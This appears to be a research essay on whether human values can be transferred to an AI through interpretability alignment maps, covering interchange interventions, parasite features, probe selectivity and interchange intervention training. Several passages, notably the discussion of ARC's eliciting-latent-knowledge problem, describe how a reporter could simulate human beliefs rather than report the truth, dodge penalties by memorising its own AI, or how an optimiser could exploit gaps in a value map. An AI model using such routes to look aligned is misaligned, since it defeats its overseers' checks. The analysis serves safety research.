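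This test isn't conclusive, because earlier studies found that later components of a language model sometimes take over the work of a removed one. A small drop could mean that Llama doesn't use the subspace, or that other components compensate for its removal. The test also can't be used for gender and verb number, because the model doesn't perform that task.

The remaining reason comes from a picture of the plane that the map uses. Sutter and colleagues moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed at each point. They measured the change in the answer for the carry, and the shift in log-probability between singular and plural verbs for verb number.

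In both suspect cases, the original prompts formed two separate groups along one diagonal of the plane, in a region where the output stayed the same. The output changed along the other diagonal. Swapping the first coordinate moves an activation partly along each diagonal, so it turns a difference between the groups into a change in output.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on a feature that Pythia-1b should use, the agreement between a subject's number and its verb. Here, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and the discriminative and steering directions could be matched. So a flexible map doesn't always create the suspicious pattern.

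The two groups of prompts lie in one region, and the output does not change between them. If the carry along this diagonal determined the answer, moving from one group to the other should cross a boundary. This is stronger evidence than the right angle, which is not decisive because a linear map can change the angle between two directions.

Together, the results are strong evidence that this alignment of the carry is parasitic. They don't rule out a carry encoded non-linearly or in an earlier layer. Feucht and colleagues located Llama's addition at layer 18, so by layer 20 the model may already have computed the sum and no longer use the carry.

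### What a parasite does to a transferred utility

An interchange intervention both reads and writes, but a transferred utility only reads. Suppose that in all the test data, well patients are in the south ward (d = +1) and ill patients are in the north ward (d = −1). As before, the network ignores the ward and sends a patient home only if s is positive, which is true of every well patient (s = +1) and no ill one (s = −1). Each of these maps passes every interchange test for "well". They disagree about an ill patient whom someone moves to the south ward, with d = +1 and s = −1:

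| Reading direction | Writing direction | IIA | Reading for the ill patient in the south ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 100% | ill |
| (D + S)/√2 | (D + S)/√2 | 100% | halfway |
| D | D + S | 100% | well |

With the last map, an AI could raise the transferred utility by moving ill patients to another ward.

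## What can be certified about transferred values under each kind of map?

The ward example shows that a perfect IIA doesn't guarantee the right values, but a good fit may still justify weaker claims, or strong ones under extra conditions. There are five claims that someone might want to certify:

1. Every state of the AI's model receives a human value.
2. The consequences of interventions receive the right values.
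3. Each concept can be set while the others stay fixed.
4. An auditor can say where the network stores each concept.
5. The fit is a fact about the network rather than about the map.

No published theorem appears to guarantee these claims for values transferred through a distributed abstraction. Arguments below without a named source are reasoned from the definitions and seem to have no published proofs.

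### A value for every state

The transferred utility U_H(τ(x)) is defined for every low-level state x if τ translates every state and U_H assigns a value to every translation. De Blanc wanted this kind of coverage across ontologies. If a systematic method translates the utility function to every ontology before the agent starts running, the agent has a complete utility function whichever ontology it comes to believe.

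Coverage alone is a weak guarantee, because even a τ that translates every state as "treated and well" provides it, by giving every state the value 2. Neuron clusters, rotated clusters, general linear maps and arbitrary bijections all provide coverage whenever each cluster has a reading function defined for all its values.

Overlapping directions can make full coverage misleading. In the example with "treated", "well" and "kidneys damaged" stored 120 degrees apart, a patient with all three properties produces the same activation as a patient with none. If presence counts as 1 and absence as 0, the utility 3W − T should be 2 for the first patient and 0 for the second. Since τ assigns only one value to that activation, the value must be wrong for at least one of them.

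Coverage doesn't show that the concepts were translated correctly either. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes an AI that cares about keeping humans around, but has its own alien concept of "humans". Such an AI assigns a value to every state, yet it would replace us with something that fits its concept and takes fewer resources to maintain.

### What exactness guarantees

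The second claim follows from exactness in one line. If a pair (τ, ω) is exact, we can apply the human utility function to both sides of the square:

$$U_L(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = U_H(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))) = U_H(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}))$$

So the transferred value of an intervention's outcome equals the value the person gives to the outcome the human model predicts. This argument doesn't use clusters, so it works for any kind of map. But it covers only the interventions on the list, and "right" here means right according to the human model.

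Small errors in the translation cause only small errors in the utility if they are small in every case. If T and W are each off by at most α, then 3W − T is off by at most 4α. IIA doesn't provide such a bound because it is an average. Suppose a map overrates 5 per cent of plans and an AI compares 100 independent plans. The chance that the map overrates at least one of them is 99.4 per cent, and if the AI chooses the plan with the highest score, it may well choose an overrated one.

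The closest published result concerns transfer between causal models whose variables already have names. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, defines the conditional value of x given y as the value x adds once y is settled, u(x, y) − u(y). He proposes that a variable's direct effects should screen off its value from everything that isn't one of its causes. For example, an antibiotic may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction. Once we know whether each happens, a risk factor for the adverse reaction shouldn't change how we value giving the drug.

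Vassend uses this condition to work out which parts of a utility function can stay the same when the causal model changes. Suppose we add kidney damage K to the human model, as a second effect of treatment with no effect on recovery. According to the condition, the value of recovery shouldn't depend on K, so the utility splits into

$$u(T, W, K) = u(W) + u(K) + u(T \mid W, K)$$

The value of recovery carries over unchanged, so only the other two terms need attention. The condition assumes that the model includes every shared effect of its variables. If kidney damage and lingering infection together caused some further harm, that harm would have to be in the model.

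Vassend's theorems are useful after a translation but don't provide one, since they contain no state map and assume that we already know which variable is recovery.

### Two maps that get the values backwards

In the 45-degree network, the correct transferred utility is √2·h₁ − 2√2·h₂. A map that swaps T and W changes the sign of the second term. Another possible mistake is to identify the concepts correctly but reverse their signs, so that treated patients count as untreated and well ones as ill. The table compares the resulting utilities:

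| T, W | h₁, h₂ | Correct map | Swapped map | Reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.41, 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| −1, +1 | 0, −1.41 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| +1, −1 | 0, 1.41 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the first two states occur without intervention. The swapped map gives the right value for both because h₂ is zero there. For the same reason, √2·h₁ + c·h₂ fits these states for any number c, so we can't learn from ordinary patients, however many we examine, that c should be −2√2.

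Interventions on T expose the swap. Suppose the AI's model works like the human one, so that recovery follows treatment unless someone intervenes on recovery. We start with an untreated, ill patient and set the coordinate that the map calls T to +1:

| Map | What actually changes | Patient afterwards | Translation | Human model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | treatment, then recovery | treated and well | T = +1, W = +1 | T = +1, W = +1 |
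| Swapped | recovery only | untreated and well | T = +1, W = −1 | T = +1, W = +1 |

The swapped map gives this patient a value of −4, while the human model predicts an outcome worth 2.

The test works only if the map determines which intervention counts as setting T. If a researcher pairs "give the drug" with do(T = +1) by hand, the swapped map passes, because the patient ends up both treated and well, and swapping two equal values changes nothing. Beckers and Halpern prevented this by computing ω from τ.

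The map with reversed signs has the opposite weakness. It passes every intervention test, because if W copies T, then −W copies −T. The map would be an exact constructive abstraction even if each concept had its own neuron, yet the utility it transfers is the negative of the correct one. A single patient known to be well is enough to expose the mistake.

Zaghw and colleagues prove a related corollary. If two abstractions use the same clusters and group the clusters' values in the same way, they differ only in the names they give the high-level values. The names hardly matter for predicting outcomes, but they matter for a utility function, because swapping "well" and "ill" would give each state the utility meant for the other.

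Sutter and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to share their inputs and outputs, which rules out reversed signs on ordinary inputs. The chart of a well patient must then give W = +1 in both. In general, certifying the second claim requires both labelled cases and interventions, since each detects errors that the other misses.

Interventions on a network can also fail to detect the swap. If T and W are in the same layer, setting one leaves the other unchanged, so only the effects on later layers can distinguish them. Suppose the network's output is to send a patient home only if she is both treated and well. Swapping the two concepts doesn't change this rule, so if T and W also agree on every input, the swapped map passes all interchange tests, even when the map uses neuron clusters.

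### Untested states

An unrestricted map can pass any finite set of tests and still reverse the value of an untested state. In the example with four patients, exchanging two activations reversed the reading of W without failing any test. The same exchange can make a correct map wrong. Suppose no test covered the activations (0, −1.41) and (0, 1.41), and a new map exchanges them before applying the old one. The new map assigns −4 to the untreated patient who recovers and 4 to the treated patient who stays ill.

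More tests don't solve the problem, because the map could still exchange two untested activations. This is true even if we require the map to be smooth, since in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can exchange two points while leaving any finite set of other points in place. The transferred values can therefore be wrong at untested activations even when the algorithm is right and the map is correct nearly everywhere.

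A linear reading can't change at one point alone. In a layer with n neurons, exact readings at n linearly independent activations determine it everywhere. The two ordinary patients in the example lie on the same line through zero, so their readings count as only one. One exact reading for the untreated patient who recovers would determine the rest. A layer with 4,096 neurons would require 4,096 such readings. Yes-or-no labels are less informative than exact readings because they show only which side of a boundary an activation is on.

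Clusters reduce the number of labels needed, even if their reading functions are not linear. Suppose T's cluster and W's cluster can each take 100 values. Once we know the clusters, 200 labels determine the whole translation. Without clusters, each of the 10,000 combinations could have its own translation and would need its own label. Even with clusters, a reading function can still wrongly map a cluster value that nobody has labelled, such as 900,000 bacteria, to "well".

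### The direct translator and the human simulator

ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge contains a more realistic version of the swapped map. In it, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond and chooses actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Since a thief might tamper with the camera, the designers also train a *reporter*, which uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

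In ARC's test case, the AI and the humans reason with different networks of linked variables. The *direct translator* computes the human variables from the AI's. For instance, the AI may have a variable for what is at each point in space, and the translator uses these to locate the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

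| What happens | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | present | present |
| Someone steals it openly | empty pedestal | gone | gone |
| Someone steals it and fakes the video | diamond | gone | present |

People can label only cases they understand, such as the first two. Both reporters answer those correctly, so training on them doesn't favour the direct translator. If the labels contain human errors, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them.

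Both reporters can serve as state maps that give every state a value. Strong abstraction excludes the simulator because it requires the AI to have a counterpart for the state "diamond gone, video shows diamond", and for the intervention of removing the diamond while keeping the video unchanged. In this small example, the simulator always gives the diamond and the video matching values, so no state of the AI translates to that one. A weaker test that checks only interventions with a translation would not exclude the simulator. In practice, the difficulty is finding the AI's variables for the diamond, which is what the reporter was supposed to do.

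Requiring varied answers doesn't help much. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the AI's internal state. A bad reporter can use that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video. It would sometimes report a theft behind a fake video, but these reports wouldn't depend on whether a theft had happened.

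ARC also considered better training data, in which a person plans tampering that fools other people and then labels the result. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer could fit these labels too, but it would still miss tampering that relies on physics unknown to humans. These are worst-case arguments, and ARC does not estimate how likely training is to produce a simulator.

Suppose that a finite set of answers to objective questions were enough to find the right translation, and that this translation depended on human values. The discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, an Alignment Forum post, raises the question of where the information about values would have come from. One commenter's first answer is that it comes from assuming a true decision boundary. For the transferred utility, the corresponding assumption is the restriction on the map, because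 the labelled cases alone don't determine the utilities of the other states.

### Explanations that fail on new inputs

A model can correctly predict the effects of interventions and still give the wrong explanation. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal. One causes the output, and the other is irrelevant. A simpler model in which the irrelevant input causes the output still counts as a valid abstraction, because the post's definition covers only interventions on the variables between input and output.

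For example, a hospital's neural network might send patients home if their lab result is good. A nurse also ticks a box, and the tick has always agreed with the lab result. A causal model in which the tick determines an intermediate variable, which determines the decision, passes all the tests. But if a patient has a tick and a bad lab result, the causal model wrongly predicts that the network will send her home.

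Sutter and colleagues require the two models to share their inputs. This excludes a model that contains only the tick, but not one that contains both inputs and uses the wrong one. Intervening on a single input would expose the mistake, but it would create a chart unlike any in the data.

One commenter suggests that such explanations should carry an explicit condition, in this case that the two inputs are equal. The post's author agrees that the condition makes the predictions correct, but denies that it makes the explanation good. Another commenter points out that for any abstraction, we can construct a model that behaves identically on all the tested inputs but differently on the next one. The author finds this unsurprising, and objects instead that the abstraction misdescribes how the model works even on the original inputs.

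A condition of this kind would be useful for transferred values. The swapped map gives the right utility whenever T = W, so we could trust it only for patients with T = W. But in the treatment example, the best state, the worst state and the state to which the swapped map assigns the highest utility all violate this condition. An AI that maximises the utility therefore has a reason to leave the region where the certificate is valid, and something other than the utility would have to keep it there.

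### Setting a concept and finding where it is

With neuron clusters, the third and fourth claims are straightforward because we set a concept by fixing its neurons, and an auditor can list those neurons.

Rotated clusters keep both properties, except that we fix rotated coordinates and the auditor has to name a subspace instead of a list of neurons. A 32-dimensional subspace of a layer with 2,304 neurons may involve all of them, but it is still well defined, and other people can test or remove it.

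Under a general linear map, a concept's location is ambiguous because the direction for writing it depends on which other concepts we hold fixed. In the network with T along (1, 0) and W along (0.5, 0.87), we change W while holding T fixed by moving the activation along (0.5, 0.87). If the other concept is instead whatever the first neuron measures, we must move the activation along (0, 1), even though we read W from the second neuron in both cases. An auditor who can read a concept may therefore not know where to write it until the whole list of concepts is settled. Setting a concept may also require a very large edit.

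If there are more concepts than dimensions, we can't set each concept while holding all the others fixed. Beckers and Halpern's example in which two concepts share the variable X₃ suggests a partial remedy. If every allowed intervention also fixes X₃ at 0, then each concept depends only on its own variable. But leaving the system alone is then not an allowed intervention, so the abstraction no longer covers the system's ordinary behaviour.

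An arbitrary bijection always lets us set one coordinate while holding the others fixed, but this may do something quite different to the network, as in the XOR example, where a change of coordinates turned setting a variable into copying one. A variable's location also loses its meaning under such a map. In the construction with four patients, each coordinate identified the whole patient, so W's coordinate contained as much information about the carer at home as about recovery.

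Even knowing exactly where a reporter reads from in the AI's computation is incomplete evidence of what it reports. ARC considered penalising reporters that read from late in the computation, since the human simulator needs the finished video and the direct translator may not. But suppose a competent robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, the AI can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, although it may not yet know whether the theft will happen. A bad reporter that simulates human beliefs can therefore also read early.

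### How much of the fit comes from the map?

For the fifth claim, we count how much freedom each kind of map has when we look for one concept in k dimensions of a layer with n neurons. A mask over neurons has n yes-or-no settings. A rotation selects a k-dimensional subspace, which takes k(n − k) numbers to specify. A general linear map selects one subspace for reading and another for writing, so it takes 2k(n − k) numbers. With k = 32 and n = 2,304, a rotation takes 72,704 numbers and a general linear map takes 145,408.

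The count understates the difference because a linear map can also amplify a small component of the activation, which makes parasite features much easier to produce. Neuron clusters can also have this problem, since a researcher may try many clusters and choose a complicated function to read them. An arbitrary bijection is unconstrained, so its fit may come entirely from the map.

Overlapping directions don't form an invertible map, and what can be certified about the transferred values depends on how the directions were found. Finding a concept in a dictionary learned without that concept's labels is more informative than searching for directions that produce the desired effect. But some directions in a large dictionary may match the concept by chance.

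Neuroscientists face a similar choice, according to Geiger and colleagues, whose paper on computational explanation defends distributed abstraction. Neuroscientists usually fit linear maps between brain recordings and the features of a computational model. Some researchers worry that arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, while others consider them unnecessarily restrictive. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

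ARC suggested a test of whether a reporter depends on a particular AI. The direct translator might decide whether the diamond is present by checking if the 38th and 187th variables are equal, and this check would produce gibberish for an AI that used those variables differently. The human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with many AIs. One could therefore penalise reporters that work with too many AIs.

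A bad reporter can get around this by memorising what its own AI looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other. It has little to memorise if the AI's model is large but has a short description, as a model of many atoms that all follow the same laws might. So a map that fits only one network doesn't necessarily reflect a fact about that network.

### The five claims compared

The table shows what each kind of map supports when it fits well in tests. The second row assumes there are labels showing which value is which.

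| Claim | Neuron clusters | Rotated clusters | General linear maps | Overlapping directions | Arbitrary bijections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state has a value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but different human states can share one activation | Yes, but the value can be arbitrary |
| Consequences have the right values | For tested interventions; gaps remain inside clusters | The same, if the rotation is right | The same, if the map is right | Approximately, when few concepts are present | Only in the tested cases |
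| Each concept can be set alone | Yes, by fixing neurons | Yes, by fixing rotated coordinates | Yes, but edits may be very large | No, if concepts outnumber dimensions | Only in the map's own coordinates |
| An auditor can say where it is | Yes, as a list of neurons | Yes, as a subspace | Partly, since reading and writing directions differ | Partly, since concepts share dimensions | No, since one coordinate can encode the whole layer |
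| The fit is a fact about the network | Mostly, if the reading functions are simple | Partly, since rotations can produce false fits | Less so, since amplification makes false fits easier | Depends on how the directions were found | No |

The first four claims can be certified almost as well for a correct rotation as for neurons. The fifth is harder to certify because there are more ways to get the rotation wrong.

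### A correct reading of a mistaken model

All five claims can hold for a network whose beliefs are false. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two samples, and the 45-degree network represents a treated but ill patient as treated and well. A perfect alignment map decodes the activation (1.41, 0) correctly and assigns it the value 2, but the patient's actual condition has the value −4. If someone edits the network's activation for an ill patient so that W becomes +1, the transferred utility rises but the patient stays ill.

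ARC limits its problem to cases where the AI knows the answer. If a robber fools the AI too, the direct translator will also report that the diamond is safe.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* divides a world model into a store of concepts and an engine that simulates what would happen in different circumstances. Finding the concept "well" in the store doesn't show that the engine predicts recovery correctly, or even that it uses that concept consistently. The essay mentions edits to a language model's facts about cheese that did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

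The error can also be in the human model. Suppose the AI's model includes some resistant infections, for which the bacteria count stays at a million despite the drug, while in the human model every treated patient recovers. The square then fails to commute under a correct translation, because that translation maps a treated patient with a resistant infection to "ill". A dishonest translation can make the square commute for every intervention on the dose by mapping all such patients to "healthy".

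If the low-level model has a single variable for the dose, the clustering rule prevents this. The dose belongs to T's cluster, so W must be computed from the bacteria count and the type of infection. Both are the same whether or not a patient with a resistant infection takes the drug, so no function of them can give "well" in one case and "ill" in the other. The mismatch stays visible, so somebody can correct the human model.

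The rule may fail because a network's later layers can contain a copy of the dose. W's cluster can include the copy while T's cluster contains the original. The clusters then share no neurons, but W can still depend on the dose, so the dishonest translation passes.

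## What can be required of an alignment map instead of neuron clusters?

A copy of the dose is enough to get around the clustering rule, so separate neurons are not a complete safeguard even where they exist. Researchers have proposed several other requirements for alignment maps, mostly for interpreting networks rather than transferring values. These requirements exclude different mistakes, and most would also exclude some correct maps.

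### Allow only linear maps

Requiring the alignment map to be linear rules out the construction that fits any algorithm to any network, because a linear map can't send each activation to an independently chosen destination. But linear maps miss codes like the onion code, and they still find parasite features, though rotations find them less often than other linear maps do.

In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris would limit the maps further. They complain that results in the field are hard to reproduce and often unfalsifiable, and they would accept only subspaces that fit the known rules of a language. Their workshop poster proposes a research programme and has no results yet. The approach would also be hard to apply to values, since there is no body of rules for "well" comparable to the rules of Turkish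 pronunciation.

### Charge for complexity

Another option is to allow flexible maps but discount what they could have achieved by themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked out how to do this for probes. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can only memorise such tags. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

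| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly anything. Shrinking its hidden layer made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

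The same idea works for alignment maps, and Sutter and colleagues mention that researchers applied it to causal abstraction in 2024. Suppose we give each patient a random bit and propose an algorithm that gives the right answer unless a swap changes the bit, in which case it reverses the answer. Although the bit is meaningless, the theorem about arbitrary invertible maps also covers this algorithm, so such a map could fit it perfectly and have no selectivity.

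Linear maps also need a control, because a flat boundary in n dimensions can separate any labelling of n + 1 points in general position. A linear map on a layer with 4,096 neurons can therefore fit random bits for thousands of inputs.

However, random labels only detect memorisation. The reversible networks that fitted two rival algorithms had probably learned to compare the objects. Such a map might fit random bits poorly, and so look selective, even though the map is computing the concept. The control therefore has to be a false rule that the map could learn, such as the rival algorithm.

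*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a good example of a control designed for a suspected shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. At the layers studied, all 50 probes score higher than this control. The average margin is 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

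Control tasks can also lead researchers to reject a good probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model got 74.5 per cent of the random tags right, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe by this measure, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. It may have scored so well on random tags because a network that stores each word's identity clearly makes any word-based labels easy to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive, not as evidence that the concept is absent.

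Sutter and colleagues list two more remedies from the probing literature: measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and looking for the *minimum description length*, which adds the bits needed to describe a probe to a penalty for its errors. Either should penalise a map that works like a lookup table, because the table grows with every new input. Neither would do much against parasite features, which need only two directions and an amplification factor. The description length also depends on the starting coordinates. In the 45-degree network, describing W takes two neurons but only one rotated coordinate.

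### Test new inputs and new values

A map that has memorised its training swaps should fail on new inputs, as one did when Sutter and colleagues tested it on new names. A stricter test also holds back some values of the concept. For example, if the concept is the month of the year, we could train the map on swaps among January to August, then test it on September to December. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) similarly uses separate test sets for source tokens that did and did not appear in training.

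This requirement doesn't exclude maps that compute the concept themselves, and it doesn't exclude every parasite. The map that made a sentence's topic control its sentiment still worked on new nouns and adjectives.

For transferred values, the most important new cases are new combinations, such as the untreated patient who recovers, because ordinary patients can't reveal the weight of h₂ in the 45-degree network.

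The test can also be too strict. A network may use one method for some inputs and another for the rest, and a map that is correct for the first method will then fail on the other inputs. Such a map is still worth keeping if we can find out which inputs it works for.

### Find out where the map holds

The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, from May 2026, is for maps of this kind. Li and colleagues proceed in four steps:

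1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap counts against the map and not the network.
2. Find an alignment with DAS or another method.
3. Try the swap in both directions for every pair of inputs, and link the two inputs if both swaps succeed. Then look for groups, or "buckets", in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

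The third step takes a lot of computation, since even 512 inputs require 261,632 swaps. Finding the largest fully linked bucket is also intractable in general, so Li and colleagues grow each bucket greedily, starting from the ten inputs with the most links.

On the task "(A and B) or C", the method first showed that one site held only C. Li and colleagues then made "A and B" a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which split that variable into A and B. They concluded that the network follows the formula as written and not the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

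They also gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked questions such as who filled the cup. They tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the sentence's position in the list. At layer 15, only 24 per cent of pairs were linked. The bucket where the hypothesis held consisted mostly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one.

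A classifier that used only the position picked out new inputs on which 90 per cent of swaps succeeded and 81 per cent of pairs were linked. With features from a sparse autoencoder, these figures rose to 98 and 97 per cent. The network's activations therefore contain better information than the position about where the map holds.

The third task, on how Llama-3.1-8B represents a city's language, used a version of DAS trained to change the language while leaving other attributes alone. Its overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, and about 10 per cent of pairs were linked. Two buckets, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each had a much higher IIA of around 98 per cent.

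That doesn't count as success for two languages, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a subspace that does nothing passes too. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the map separates a few large groups without representing language in general. A bucket supports an alignment only if the concept varies within it, as the position does in the Gemma example.

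Bucketing can give the explicit condition for trusting a map. It can't show that the map works for the right reason, because a parasite that works on every pair of inputs would put all the inputs in one large bucket. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and they expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Fix the coordinates first

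An alignment map has less freedom if we choose its coordinates before the hypothesis. We could train a sparse autoencoder without specifying which concepts we want, and then choose only which of its features belong to "well". We then couldn't make the swaps succeed by adjusting the directions.

A correct alignment can fail this requirement because an autoencoder may divide the activations differently from how people divide the world. Zaghw and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can split one concept across several features. They also mention newer methods that learn groups of directions together and recover visual concepts that typically have two to four dimensions. On the interpretability benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons.

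False alignments can also pass. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues speculate that a sparse autoencoder could compress a discriminative direction and an unrelated steering direction into one feature. This parasite feature would then be in the coordinates before anyone proposed a hypothesis.

A stronger version of the requirement is to use methods that provably identify blocks, which is what Zaghw and colleagues call clusters of learned coordinates. *Independent subspace analysis* looks for statistically independent subspaces. *Additive decoders*, like those in the experiment on moving edits between networks, reconstruct the data as a sum with one term per block. If their assumptions hold, these methods recover the same blocks every time, though the order of the blocks and the coordinates inside each one may differ. Zaghw and colleagues' theorem shows that neither difference affects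 an abstraction built on those blocks.

The assumptions are a problem for human values because the things people care about affect one another. Suppose recovery (W) usually, but not always, follows treatment (T). Let N be +1 if the outcome matches the treatment and −1 if it doesn't, so that W = T × N. If surprises are equally common with and without treatment, T and N are independent, but T and W are not. A method that looks for independent variables may then return one cluster for treatment and another for whether the outcome was surprising. Recovery would depend on both clusters, as in the XOR example, even though the method worked perfectly.

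### Keep edits within the normal range

We could also reject any map whose edits produce activations that the network never produces naturally. This requirement should exclude maps that work through hidden pathways, and Grant and colleagues' extra training term helps enforce it.

Measuring distance from natural activations failed to expose the pathways that Liu and Chen planted. Parasites are even harder to detect, because the steering direction may be one the model uses all the time. Sutter and colleagues point out that the edited activation may then be one the model does produce, but for other inputs.

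A strict version of the rule would also prohibit combinations that never occur in the data, and we need those combinations to tell a correct map from a swapped one.

### Remove the subspace

If a network uses a concept, deleting the concept should harm the network's performance. But removing an entire layer harms almost any task, so this requirement alone favours large clusters. Comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random subspaces of the same size corrects for this.

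It is better to predict the particular mistake that removing a feature should cause. Salhan and Voudouris illustrate this with Turkish pronunciation, where the n in "sen" changes to the "ng" sound before a suffix that starts with g. Deleting the feature for this rule should leave a plain n in "sen" + "ge". Activating it artificially should produce the "ng" sound in "sen" + "de", where it doesn't belong. Likewise, a model that loses the carry in addition should answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64.

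A removal test excludes idle directions, such as the ward in the hospital example, provided we remove the direction that the map reads. Removing the direction that the map writes also removes the steering direction, so the network performs worse. The test can reject a genuine concept if other parts of the network compensate for its removal.

### Train the network to use the clusters

All of these requirements take the network as it is, whereas *interchange intervention training* (IIT) changes it. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) assign each concept a cluster of neurons in advance, run interchange interventions on it during training, and adjust the weights so that the network's outputs match the high-level model's predictions. DAS leaves the weights alone and adjusts the map.

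Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only if both of its binary inputs are 1. The first neuron is supposed to hold the first input, and the second neuron the second:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. But if the base input is (0, 1) and the first neuron takes its value from the source input (1, 0), the high-level model predicts "true", while the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent. After a single training step, the two large weights are about 0.50 and 0.55, the threshold is about 0.95, and all 32 swaps succeed.

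No input produces the swapped state (0.45, 0.5), so a strict range requirement would rule out the training that corrects this network. After training, the second input still has a weight of 0.05 in the first neuron, so perfect IIA doesn't mean that a cluster holds only its own concept.

If the training error reaches zero over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network for these swaps. Geiger and colleagues don't expect the error to reach zero in practice. The IIA can be perfect, as it is here, while the error is still above zero.

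Geiger and colleagues report that the extra constraint improved performance, although one would expect it to do the opposite. They tried IIT on a visual task in which one handwritten digit points to another, on following written commands in a grid world, and on judging how two sentences are related. In all their experiments, IIT did better than multi-task training and data augmentation, the two other ways they tried of using the same causal model. The networks trained with IIT also generalised better to systematically new cases.

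These results may not carry over to a large general-purpose model. The networks were fairly small (the largest was BERT), and for each task somebody could write down a suitable algorithm beforehand. A designer who wrote down the wrong algorithm would train the network to use it.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT for patients with type 1 diabetes, cautions that results can depend on which parts of the network the concepts are assigned to.

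IIT doesn't prevent false alignments from fitting either. When Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use one algorithm in assigned clusters, a reversible network could still fit the rival algorithm to it. IIT still helps an auditor, who no longer has to search for a map because the training procedure specifies the clusters.

### Who argues for what?

The requirement of neuron clusters seems to have come more from early practice than from argument. Sutter and colleagues note that the first causal abstraction methods for neural networks implicitly assumed a privileged basis. The closest defence of the requirement is Beckers's claim that only constructive maps suit realistic causal models. But this claim concerns the variables of causal models in general, so someone could accept it and still choose rotated coordinates as the variables.

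Linear maps are the default, and Sutter and colleagues' paper on the non-linear representation dilemma supports using them where there is reason to think the relevant concepts are linear. Salhan and Voudouris want stricter limits than linearity, and tests of whether a feature is necessary and sufficient.

*Parasite Features*, which shares several authors with the paper on the dilemma, leans further towards expressive maps. Because evidence for complicated representations is growing, it encourages researchers to use more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as they check rigorously for parasites.

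The two papers differ mainly in emphasis and share a difficulty. A check detects only the mistakes it was designed for. A restriction works without anyone having to anticipate a particular mistake, but a restriction to linear maps can hide a non-linear concept without warning.

### One map against all the requirements

The map that seemed to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B is a good test case because the carry is a plausible concept and the evidence suggests that the map is parasitic. This map is a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates.

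| Requirement | Does it reject the map? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations only | Yes | Rotations alone didn't fit the carry |
| Any linear map | No | The map is linear |
| Low complexity | No | It adds at most four numbers to a rotation |
| Control task | Yes | Maps that made the carry change the answer by 1 to 9 also worked |
| New inputs | No | It worked on sums outside its training data |
| Bucketing | Probably not | Most swaps succeed, so most inputs should fall in one bucket |
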